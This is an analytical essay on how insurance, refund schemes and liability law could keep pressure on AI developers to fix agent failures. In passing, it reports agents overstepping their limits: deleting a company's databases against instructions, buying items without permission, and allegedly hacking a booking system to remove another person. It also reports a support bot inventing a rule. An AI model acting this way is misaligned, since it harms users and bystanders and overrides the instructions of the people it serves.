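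Cyber insurers have moved less far. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that they are mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI instead of excluding it. If an agent's mistake leads to an ordinary breach, the policy may well pay. Cases like PocketOS, where the agent had permission to access the system, are more difficult. Cover for AI claims can also be much smaller than the policy's overall limit. In Salangsang's example, a programme with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim.

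AI exclusions could strengthen the pressure on developers, though they leave some victims unpaid. A business that has to pay for its agent's mistakes, and knows it, has more reason to pick a reliable developer, demand better terms or keep the agent away from important systems. The insurance specialist Erin Kenneally says that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies and many have lost AI cover anyway (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Her company sells evidence for pricing AI risk, so it gains from concern about the gap. If she is right, many businesses will not change their behaviour until an insurer rejects a claim.

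### Policies written for AI

A small group of specialist insurers is selling cover that names AI explicitly.

| Provider | What the policy covers | Limits or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A model that performs worse than an agreed target | Insurer and customer agree on the measure in advance |
| Armilla AI | Underperformance, false output and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million |
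| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Harm caused by AI agents | Up to $50 million; works with an audited safety standard |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a business's use of generative AI | Aimed at medium-sized and large businesses |
| AXA XL | Tampering with training data, infringement and some regulatory violations | Only for businesses that develop or run their own models |

Munich Re has sold its policy since 2018. The policy defines failure clearly, but it creates an uneven incentive to improve. If a vendor insures a promise that its model will be right 95% of the time, the policy pays if accuracy falls to 92%. A vendor whose model is already right 96% of the time gains nothing under the policy by reaching 98%, although its customers would see half as many errors. For a vendor below the target, the incentive depends on whether the insurer raises the premium after a bad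 result.

AIUC tries to make safety a condition of cheaper insurance. Its standard, AIUC-1, sets out safeguards for AI agents, and independent auditors then try to make the agent leak data, invent facts or take dangerous actions. Kvist, a co-founder, told Goldman that agents that pass could get better insurance terms, much as cars with airbags do. The plan addresses the right problem, because developers and deployers would pay less to insure safer systems. Goldman's account, from the company's launch in July 2025, describes how the incentive should work, but there is not yet a public comparison of failure rates in audited and unaudited agents.

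A vendor that fails an audit might retrain its model or just add a filter that blocks the test cases. Such a filter may miss variations of the same mistake.

The start-up Harbor plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer that can stop an agent mid-task has much more control than one that sends a questionnaire once a year. But like the controls that Xu and colleagues tested, Harbor's monitoring catches failures late, and the developer may never hear about the actions it blocked.

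Developers themselves can buy only limited cover. OpenAI had reportedly secured up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in 2025, while some claims against developers ran into billions. OpenAI and Anthropic have explored setting up captives, insurance companies owned by the business they insure. CSIS objects that a captive adds nothing to the wider insurance market. But a captive better preserves the pressure to fix failures, because the developer is still spending its own money. The pass-through share stays close to one unless the captive passes the risk to another insurer.

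### The argument that insurers restore the pressure

Insurance creates moral hazard, but insurers also have a reason to make customers careful, because they pay the claims. Cristian Trout, a researcher at AIUC, argues that this incentive can outweigh the moral hazard. He finished the research before he joined AIUC, but the company has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

Trout (2026) claims in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers help most where companies already had too little reason to take care. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but gets nothing for protecting them. An insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house, so it may pay for precautions that no single owner would.

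He sees similar gaps among AI developers. They are racing for a huge market, and a company that pays for safety research shares the benefits with its competitors. One terrible accident could damage the whole industry's reputation, yet each company would prefer that the others pay to prevent it. An insurer would also charge a developer a premium this year for part of the potential losses that exceed the developer's assets.

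Workers' compensation is a historical example of companies and their insurers paying for harm. In the 1910s, American laws made employers clearly liable for workplace injuries. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945.

This supports the broader idea that payment leads to prevention, since employers control the machines, training and working hours. It is weaker evidence about insurers. The laws changed who paid and also led insurers to begin inspecting, so the fall in injuries could be due to either change or both. To isolate the insurers' contribution, researchers would need to compare insured employers with employers that were liable but uninsured. The decline Trout cites is also harder to attribute to the laws because it began more than a decade after them and continued through a depression, a war and great changes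 in machinery.

Nuclear power is a better example of insurers judging a new risk. By the 1970s, they estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, while the latest government report at the time put it at once in 20,000 years. Trout says the insurers were within the right order of magnitude. They had very little data, so insurers may be able to price AI risk despite the lack of past claims.

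But pricing a risk accurately does not reduce it. Serious incidents at American reactors have since fallen by more than a factor of ten, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives insurers a good deal of the credit because they inspect plants and rate their safety. A powerful federal regulator was doing much the same, though. Trout also acknowledges that the government's own cover for nuclear accidents charged essentially flat rates, so premiums were only part of the reason incidents fell. Insurers also had only about a hundred large plants to watch, all in known places, whereas AI models run inside thousands of businesses.

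### The argument that premiums will ignore safety

Law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy researcher Josephine Wolff expect insurers to be much less useful. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), they predict that insurers will set premiums mainly by a company's size and industry, because judging the safety of its AI is expensive and difficult. Such pricing could keep insurers solvent, but safety work would not lower a company's premium.

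In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) do not think this applies to every AI risk. Car crashes are frequent and hard to hide, so insurers could probably learn to price coverage for self-driving cars. Schwarcz and Wolff count agents that place unwanted orders or transfer money wrongly among the harder cases, because outsiders rarely see those mistakes and companies have little reason to report them.

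Trout replies that crude premiums still help if they rise with the scale on which a company uses AI, because they at least make risky activity more expensive. That is true, but such premiums do little to lower the failure rate because they give the developer no direct reason to fix anything. Suppose an insurer charges $1 for every 1,000 tasks, and an agent performs 10 million tasks a year. The premium is $10,000. It falls to $5,000 if the developer halves the agent's use, but stays at $10,000 if the developer halves the agent's failures.

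Trout also thinks AI will be easier to assess than nuclear plants were, because an insurer can cheaply try to make a live system fail. This is his best answer to Schwarcz and Wolff, since historical claims would matter less if an insurer could run 10,000 trial purchases and count the mistakes. But the tests would have to resemble real use, and the insurer would have to repeat them whenever the model changed. Trout and colleagues say the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months, so results from last year's tests could be badly out of date.

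### What happened with cyber insurance

Both sides cite cyber insurance as evidence. The market grew after a 2002 California law required companies to tell people about breaches of their personal data. Victims sued, and businesses bought insurance to cover the legal costs. By 2012 the US government hoped that insurers would discover which security measures worked and reward customers for adopting them.

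Schwarcz and Wolff say most insurers instead set prices by revenue and industry, for two reasons. The long questionnaires insurers sent customers could miss important details. A company might truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to sign in, but have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Closer inspection would also have annoyed customers, who could go to a less demanding insurer. In 2019 and 2020 a surge in ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, took insurers by surprise, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

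Trout finds later years more encouraging. Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on certain measures to require. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. This counts against Schwarcz and Wolff, because a condition of cover can change behaviour even if the premium does not. But nobody has shown how much of the change insurers caused, and expensive attacks also gave companies their own reason to adopt better security.

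Trout also mentions that cyber insurance is profitable and that its loss ratios, the share of premiums paid out in claims, are under control. These are weak evidence about security, because insurers can improve both by raising prices. If an insurer collects $100 million and pays out $70 million, its loss ratio is 70%. If it then doubles its prices and claims rise to $90 million, the ratio falls to 45% even though customers are losing more.

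The cyber insurance record therefore favours Schwarcz and Wolff on premiums and gives Trout some support on conditions of cover. Those conditions may not transfer easily to AI. Hinton cites Kenneally as saying that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. For example, multi-factor authentication would not have stopped PocketOS's agent, which already had valid access.

### Lawyers who kept the findings

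The two sides agree about one troubling practice. After a cyberattack on a company, its insurer may provide lawyers, who oversee the outside experts investigating the attack. Because a written report could become evidence that the company had been negligent, the lawyers have sometimes stopped the experts from sharing their findings with the company, even though it needs to repair its systems.

This can save the insurer money in court while making another attack more likely. It also limits what the insurer learns. Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers do not always know which safeguards were in place during the incidents they paid for, partly because their lawyers did not want the information recorded. Without those records, an insurer cannot work out which safeguards deserve a discount.

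The same thing could happen after an AI failure. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files and the deployer's insurer takes charge of the claim. The agent's log may show that the deployer gave it too much access, so the lawyers have a reason to keep the log private. The developer then couldn't find out why its model deleted the files despite an instruction not to.

Trout and his opponents both want laws that make such information harder to hide. Trout points out that breach notification laws made it harder for insurers and their customers to conceal incidents. He also favours liability without proof of negligence for the worst AI disasters, because companies would gain less from hiding carelessness. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers could require a structured report on the cause before settling a major claim. The report would help only if it reached someone who could fix the system.

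### Harm to customers and harm to everyone else

Much of the disagreement concerns catastrophes, and Trout's argument is weaker for failures like an AI agent booking the wrong hotel. His longer paper separates accidents that hurt a company's customers from those that hurt outsiders. Like Polinsky and Shavell, he expects customers to supply some of the pressure to prevent the first kind, so he concludes that insurers have limited scope to make companies more careful about those accidents.

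In a footnote, Trout cites Jon Hanson and Kyle Logue's argument that insurance which pays consumers directly for product accidents probably increases harm overall. Such insurance is even closer to the refund schemes now on offer, and the American Express pledge would work in much the same way. Trout's argument, the leading one that insurers restore the pressure they remove, was therefore never meant to cover this case, and Trout accepts Hanson and Logue's opposing argument about it.

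Insurance for businesses that deploy agents may also exclude the faults that matter most. Three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so the shared failures that Xu and colleagues modelled are a serious risk. For this reason, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses they cannot yet insure, such as those from failures by the underlying model's supplier. This would protect insurers from bankruptcy, but they would have no money at stake when the model is at fault, and so little reason to press the developer to fix it.

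## Scheme designs that keep pressure on developers

When a card network refunds users at its own expense, or an insurer excludes faults in the underlying model, the developer pays little or nothing. Several designs could change this. Each should be judged by whether it raises the share of compensation the developer pays, whether it keeps failures visible to people who can fix them, and what burden it places on users and small firms.

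### Recovering refunds from the developer

Recourse is a payer's right to recover its money from whoever caused the loss. A card network with this right could refund a cardholder within days and bill the AI agent's developer later. The cardholder wouldn't have to wait for the companies to agree on a cause, and the network would have a reason to find out what the agent did.

Small losses are hard to recover one at a time. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. If finding out why an agent made a mistake takes $40 of staff time, nobody will pursue a $31 claim.

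A network could investigate a random sample instead. Suppose it refunds 10,000 purchases by one agent in a month, at $50 each, and examines 200 of them. If the agent was at fault in 140, the network bills the developer for 70% of the $500,000, or $350,000. Sampling error could move that bill by about $32,000 either way, but the investigation costs $8,000 instead of the $400,000 it would cost to examine every purchase.

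Evidence of an AI failure may be scattered across several companies. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing links the charge to the task. Luitel suggests giving each task a reference number that every company would record, and having the retailer check the user's approved limits before taking payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already supplies some of this evidence, but it doesn't specify who bears the loss.

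A network could use the contract that developers sign to register their agents to make them reimburse whoever compensates users. Without such a contract, the payer depends largely on whatever legal claim the user had against the developer. Even with one, a small developer might not have the cash to cover a bad month's payouts.

### The legal minimum in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. It counts software as a product, and its explanatory recitals clarify that this includes AI systems used over the internet and that the developer counts as the manufacturer. The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

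| Loss | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property other than the defective product | Yes, unless the owner used it only for work |
| Deleted or corrupted data | Yes, unless the owner used the data for work |
| Financial loss without any of the above | No |
| Invasion of privacy or discrimination | Not on its own |

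Most of a shopping agent's mistakes fall in the fourth row. If an agent books a family's hotel room for the wrong weekend, the family loses money, but nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. A coding agent deleted PocketOS's databases, but the company couldn't have claimed under the directive either, because only individuals can claim and data used for work isn't covered. Someone whose agent deleted family photographs could claim, but may have no financial loss to recover if a free backup exists. Victims keep any other rights they have under national law or a contract.

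For the harm the directive does cover, a contract cannot waive or cap the developer's liability to the injured person, so a clause limiting it to 12 months' fees would have no effect. National law can't impose a cap either. An insurer that has taken over the victim's rights can bring the claim and seek to recover money from the developer.

The victim still has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. But a court will presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence when required, or if the product lacks logging that the law demands. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works. These rules make poor record-keeping riskier for developers.

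Under the directive, a manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale, but not if it came from a software update under the manufacturer's control. A substantial update counts as a new product, so an older agent could come under the directive the first time its developer changes it substantially. In most cases, developers can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for AI, though member states may remove it for some products.

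### The position in the United States

A payer has weaker grounds for a claim under American law. Haykel reports that US courts have typically treated standalone software as a service, which keeps it outside product liability, although this may be changing. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable under current law. Without strict liability, a victim would have to show that the company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its system.

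Under the negligence standard, a developer that has taken reasonable precautions owes nothing, however many failures remain. What counts as reasonable is also unsettled, because the industry's safety practices are still developing. Even so, Calo expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Another law professor, Anat Lior, points out that courts can sometimes infer fault from an event, such as a self-driving car running a red light, without examining the software.

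Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. It would generally require agents that act for users to log their actions as they happen. Luitel objects that the bill wouldn't expressly require companies to link their records, so the dispute over the shirt could remain unresolved.

### Premiums that follow claims

Experience rating bases a company's insurance premium on its own past claims. The best evidence on it comes from workers' compensation, because researchers have decades of claims to study.

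In *Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating*, Tompa, Cullen and McLeod (2012) found moderate evidence from six studies that injuries become less frequent after experience rating is introduced. They also found moderate evidence from seven studies that stronger rating is associated with fewer and less severe injuries.

California rates each employer by comparing its workers' compensation claims with the average for firms of similar size in the same industry. A rating above 100% usually means a higher premium. *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared 14,757 employers whose rating rose from below 100% to above it with 226,177 other rated employers. Claims fell 3% further at the employers whose rating rose than at the others in the first year, and 8% further by the third year.

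An employer usually gets a bad rating after an unusually bad year, and would have improved even without the rating. At these employers, claims dropped from about 200 per $100 million of payroll to about 121 before the new rating took effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the change from the calmer year, which corrects for one-off bad luck but not for problems that fade slowly, such as a dangerous building project that takes three years to finish. The researchers work for the bureau that runs California's rating system.

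The evidence on newly rated employers is less precise. Their claims fell 17% further than those of similar unrated employers, but the margin of error runs from a 41% fall to a 17% rise. WorkCompCentral reports that a RAND study found losses were 6% to 9% lower among newly rated firms.

Experience rating works less well for small firms. In California, a worse rating reduced claims by an average of 8% at medium-sized employers, 5% at large ones and only 2% at small ones. Chance also accounts for more of a small firm's record, so insurers give it less weight, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries. The same would be true of AI. An agent that makes 1,000 purchases a month and gets 1% of them wrong will average 10 failures a month, but could easily have 5 or 15 by chance. With a million purchases, the number will usually be within 2% of 10,000, which is precise enough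 to adjust the premium every month.

Insurers may not adjust premiums much after a claim unless required to. In the slides *Experience Rating Workers’ Compensation Insurance* (2012), Neuhauser, Mendeloff and Seabury estimated that a $10,000 claim raised a small employer's premium by about 16% under compulsory experience rating, compared with about 0.5% for employers exempt from it.

### Employers that hide claims

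Strong experience rating also rewards employers for hiding injuries. Neuhauser and colleagues give the example of a small employer whose premiums rise by $12,000 over three years because of one $3,700 claim. Since the employer pays more than three times the loss, it has as strong a reason to keep the injury from being reported as to prevent it.

The Institute for Work & Health's *Claim suppression study in B.C. finds under-claiming of work injury* (2021) reports that employers in British Columbia pressured or induced workers not to claim in 4% to 13% of work injuries. Suppression seems to be more common where employers pay bonuses for incident-free workplaces, according to the Journal of Commerce's *Health researchers dig into B.C. injury claims*.

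Suppression probably doesn't explain all of the improvement in California. Claims for injuries that kept people off work are harder to hide, yet by the third year they had fallen 11%, even more than claims in general.

Ontario's experience is less reassuring. The province gives employers a rebate or charges them extra at the end of the year, depending on their claims. *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* (Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues, 2013) studied 21,558 firms there between 1998 and 2007. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Is experience rating hurting prevention efforts?*, the main result was that claims shifted from those that involved time off work to those that didn't, while the total number did not change significantly. Employers may have helped injured people return sooner, which is useful, but they don't seem to have prevented more injuries.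 An AI developer could do something similar by offering annoyed users free credits before they file a claim.

### Deductibles and collateral

A deductible is the part of a loss that the insured company pays before the insurer pays anything. With a deductible of $1,000 per claim, a developer would pay all of a $50 shopping error and 5% of a $20,000 trading loss. The developer would therefore bear the full cost of ordinary mistakes, while the insurer would cover most of the cost of rare losses that could ruin the developer. I think this is the simplest way to insure a developer while keeping its reason to fix common faults.

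An annual deductible is worse. If refunds run at $50,000 a month and the developer pays the first $250,000 each year, it reaches the limit after five months and pays nothing toward refunds for the other seven. The insurer can avoid this by making the developer pay a fixed percentage of every further claim. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* recommends tools of this kind, but warns that badly set ones can lead companies to buy too little cover or delay reporting losses.

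A deductible for the user gives them a reason to check the basket, but it also hides small failures, because nobody will claim for a $40 mistake if they must cover the first $50 themselves.

Collateral ensures that the developer's share of the compensation is available. In the simulation by Hua and colleagues, reliable providers posted so little collateral that compensation could weaken the pressure on them. A required minimum would prevent this, but it would tie up cash. An agent with 10,000 open bookings of $200 each would need $600,000 to cover 30% of them. A large developer could easily afford that, but it might keep a start-up out of the market. Releasing the money after a week instead of a month would cut the sum by about three quarters, but the collateral would not cover failures discovered after that week.

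### Splitting the loss with the deployer

When a travel site builds a booking agent on another company's model, the site writes the agent's instructions and decides whether the agent asks the user before paying. The model's developer controls how well the model understands dates. Both companies can prevent failures, so a sensible scheme might charge both.

A fixed split is cheap to run because nobody has to establish the cause of each failure. Britain split scam refunds evenly between banks, and receiving banks did more to stop scams after the split began. But a developer that paid only half of each refund would not have enough reason to make the $200,000 fix in the earlier example, which pays for itself only if the developer bears at least 57%.

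Splitting the loss by fault makes the right company pay when the cause is clear. When it isn't, each company can blame the other. The European Union's directive lets the victim recover the full amount from either company if both are liable. But a component maker can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the finished product's design or from instructions the product's manufacturer gave it. Developers will probably use this defence against deployers.

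The directive also lets a business that uses a small company's software agree not to seek recourse against that company. The victim can still sue the small company. The agreement protects start-ups from bills they couldn't pay, but the company that wrote the faulty code will often have less to lose.

A scheme could instead charge the developer and the deployer the full loss each. For a $50 loss, each would pay $50, the user would receive $50, and the other $50 would go into a fund. Both companies would then have a reason to take every precaution that is worth its cost. But both would also gain from keeping failures quiet, because each claim that a user drops would save them $100 in total.

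A deployer that compensates users may choose a remedy that doesn't fix the fault. In April 2025 a support chatbot for Cursor, a coding assistant, invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device, and many customers cancelled. Haykel reports that Cursor's chief executive apologised, issued refunds and promised to label AI replies. Labels warn customers but don't stop the chatbot from inventing rules.

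### Rewarding hospitals for safety measures

An insurer can also reward specific precautions, regardless of the number of claims. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, began doing this on a large scale in 2018 with its Maternity Incentive Scheme. Cole explains in *NHSR Maternity Incentive Scheme Year 5 compliance and assurance* that NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, pay an extra 10% of their maternity premium into a fund. A trust that shows it has carried out ten safety actions gets its contribution back. In the sixth year, contributions ranged from £140,000 to £3.86 million, according to NHS Resolution (2025).

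Most people involved in the Maternity Incentive Scheme considered it very effective at making trust boards prioritise maternity safety, according to researchers at THIS Institute, a Cambridge research centre that helped to evaluate it. NHS Resolution's *The Maternity Incentive Scheme Evaluation* adds that the scheme gave staff leverage to press for improvements. The share of trusts that met all ten actions rose from 53% in the first year to 84% in the sixth.

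It is much less clear that mothers and babies became safer. In the evaluation, statistically significant links between compliance and other data were hard to find, mainly because so many trusts complied that there was little variation to study. That explanation is plausible, but it means that £3.86 million can depend on actions whose effect nobody has measured. NHS Resolution led the evaluation of its own scheme, so it had little reason to understate the benefits.

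False certification is a known weakness. Trusts report their own compliance and gain financially from a good report, and later checks have downgraded some of them. Downgrades have become less common, which NHS Resolution attributes to better governance and understanding of the scheme. Trusts may also have become better at producing the paperwork. An incorrect certificate is especially harmful because it reassures the board about a ward that still has a problem.

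A trust's size did not seem to prevent it from complying, but the scheme added to staff's reporting work and stress. Trusts that fell short could apply for money to help them improve, and received £47.2 million in total. This softened the penalty for failure, though taking money from a struggling maternity unit and giving nothing back could have made it less safe. For 2026–27, NHS Resolution has reduced the scheme's ten actions to six and put more emphasis on results.

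An AI insurer that gives discounts for audited safeguards should expect similar results. Developers would probably adopt the listed safeguards, but failures might not fall. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* warns that insured companies may favour controls that are easy to display over those that reduce the danger. The discount also leaves the pass-through share unchanged, since the developer receives the discount however many errors its agent makes.

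Some proposals go further and offer immunity from lawsuits to companies that accept audits and disclose how they work. Haykel explains that companies could then be open about their failures without handing evidence to people who might sue them. But with immunity, the developer would pay nothing for covered harm. Prevention would then depend on customers' reactions and on how well the auditors had anticipated what could go wrong.

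### Investigating causes and publishing claims

Users should not have to wait for an investigation. An insurer can pay them at once and hold back part of what it owes the insured company. For example, it might reimburse a deployer for 80% of a month's refunds and release the other 20% when it receives a report on the most common error. If refunds totaled $50,000, the deployer would have $10,000 at stake. One report per type of error would be enough. It would have to include the model version, the user's instruction and what the agent did, and the insurer would have to send it to the developer.

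Writing a report is much easier than fixing a fault, so the insurer could release the money only after a new version of the agent passes a test. However, small improvements are hard to detect. If the old version gets the date wrong in 2% of bookings and the new one in 1%, a tester needs about 2,300 trial bookings with each version to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference. A large insurer could easily run that many in a simulated shop, but it would probably be too much trouble for a small deployer.

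Payers could also publish claims by type of failure. British bank customers largely ignored published fraud figures, but claims figures would be more useful to businesses choosing a model. For example, a fall from 400 wrong dates per million bookings to 90 after an update would be good evidence of a fix. Publication doesn't make the developer pay anything directly, so its effect depends on whether those businesses switch.

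The figures would need careful handling. A developer that makes claiming easy will look worse than one that hides the form. Companies might therefore discourage claims, much as bonuses for incident-free workplaces can discourage workers from reporting injuries. A single extra error could double a small developer's rate. Users could also lose some privacy, since records detailed enough to trace a failure can reveal what a person bought and where.

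### When most losses go unclaimed

A developer that pays every claim in full still pays for only part of the harm if most victims never claim. About half of workers in British Columbia who lose time to a work injury don't report it to the compensation board. The most common reasons are not knowing that they could claim or how to apply (40%) and thinking it wasn't worth the time (36%), according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Nature and extent of claim suppression in B.C.’s workers’ compensation system* (2021). People who lose $50 to an AI shopping agent may be even less likely to claim.

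A penalty on top of compensation can make up the difference. Suppose an agent causes 100 losses of $50, and one victim in four claims. The total harm is $5,000, but the developer pays only 25 × $50, or $1,250. To face the full harm, it has to pay $200 for each claimed loss, because 25 × $200 is $5,000. In general, if victims claim a fraction c of their losses and each loss is L, then

payment per claimed loss = L / c

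When c is one quarter, the developer has to pay four times the loss, which is $200 for a $50 loss. The user should still receive only $50, because some users would try to provoke mistakes if they received the whole $200. The other $150 could go to a public body or a fund for testing agents.

This calculation leaves out the business that failures already cost the developer, which in the earlier example is $20 without a refund and $5 with one. With one loss in four claimed and refunded at the developer's expense, the average failure costs it

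¼ × ($50 + $5) + ¾ × $20 = $28.75

The fix costs about $33 per failure prevented, so the developer would not make it, even while paying every claim. Raising the average to $50 would require paying $135 per claimed loss, or 2.7 times the loss. A multiplier of four is therefore right only if customers don't react to failures at all.

A multiplier raises the cost of each accepted claim, which gives the developer more reason to suppress claims. If the developer discourages half of the remaining claimants, its payments fall from $5,000 to $2,500 unless somebody notices and doubles the multiplier. The developer therefore shouldn't handle the claims or estimate how many are missing. An independent auditor could estimate the number by checking a random sample of purchases against users' instructions. Very low claim rates make the penalty impractical. Fewer than 2% of patients injured by medical negligence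 receive any money, so the penalty for malpractice would have to exceed fifty times the harm, and one mistaken verdict could bankrupt a hospital.

Finding the unclaimed losses would be better. An agent's log can show a wrong date or a price above the limit before the user notices, and a payer could refund those errors automatically. If that raised the share of compensated losses from one in four to three in four, the simple multiplier would fall from 4 to about 1.3. The payer would also see more of the failures.

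### One shopping agent under three schemes

An agent might make 100,000 purchases a month and get 1% of them wrong, with each error costing $50. If every affected user claims and gets a refund, halving the errors for a year with the $200,000 fix from the earlier example would save the developer $300,000 in refunds and $30,000 in lost business.

| Scheme (invented numbers) | Saving in payments | Total saving | Does the developer make the fix? |
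|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance at a flat price | $0 | $30,000 | No |
| Insurance whose premium changes by 70% of any change in claims | $210,000 | $240,000 | Yes |
| Network refund, with 80% recovered from the developer | $240,000 | $270,000 | Yes |

Suppose a user asks for a coat that will arrive by Friday, the shop's page promises Friday, the coat comes on Monday, and the companies dispute the cause. An insurer that charges a flat price can pay the claim anyway, which is good for the user, but it has no reason to find out whether the agent misread the page. With experience rating, the insurer has to decide whether the claim belongs on the developer's record, and the developer will contest it because each $50 claim adds $35 to its premium. Disputes also threaten recourse. If they cut the network's recovery rate from 80% to 40%, the developer's total saving drops to $150,000 and it no longer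 makes the fix. Billing from an audited sample would help if both sides accept the auditor's judgement.

If the developer changes the model every month, a flat premium will be out of date almost immediately, and a bad update won't cost the developer anything extra until the policy is renewed. Experience rating can be just as slow. California bases each premium on three years of claims, ending a year before the policy starts. On that timetable, the $210,000 saving would arrive in three instalments of $70,000, two, three and four years after the fix. At a 10% annual discount rate, those instalments are worth about $158,000. The $30,000 in business raises the total to $188,000, so the developer would skip the fix. The premium would also depend on dozens of versions nobody uses any more.

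Recourse handles frequent updates best because the network can bill each refund to the version that caused it. This requires the log to record the version, and the cause can still be uncertain if a deployer rewrites its instructions on the day of an update.

All three schemes fail when the harm isn't financial. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The user had no loss to claim for, and the person who lost the place was not a customer. A flat-priced insurer would receive no claim, an experience-rated developer would keep a clean record, and a network would have no refund to recover. The same is true if an agent gives a user's home address to a dozen shops.

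A scheme could set fixed payments, such as $100 for each address disclosed without permission, but someone would have to choose the amounts and detect the failures. Publicity sometimes gets failures fixed without any payment. In 2021 Amazon's Alexa suggested that a child touch a penny to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug. Haykel reports that Amazon quickly updated Alexa to block similar suggestions after the incident made the news.
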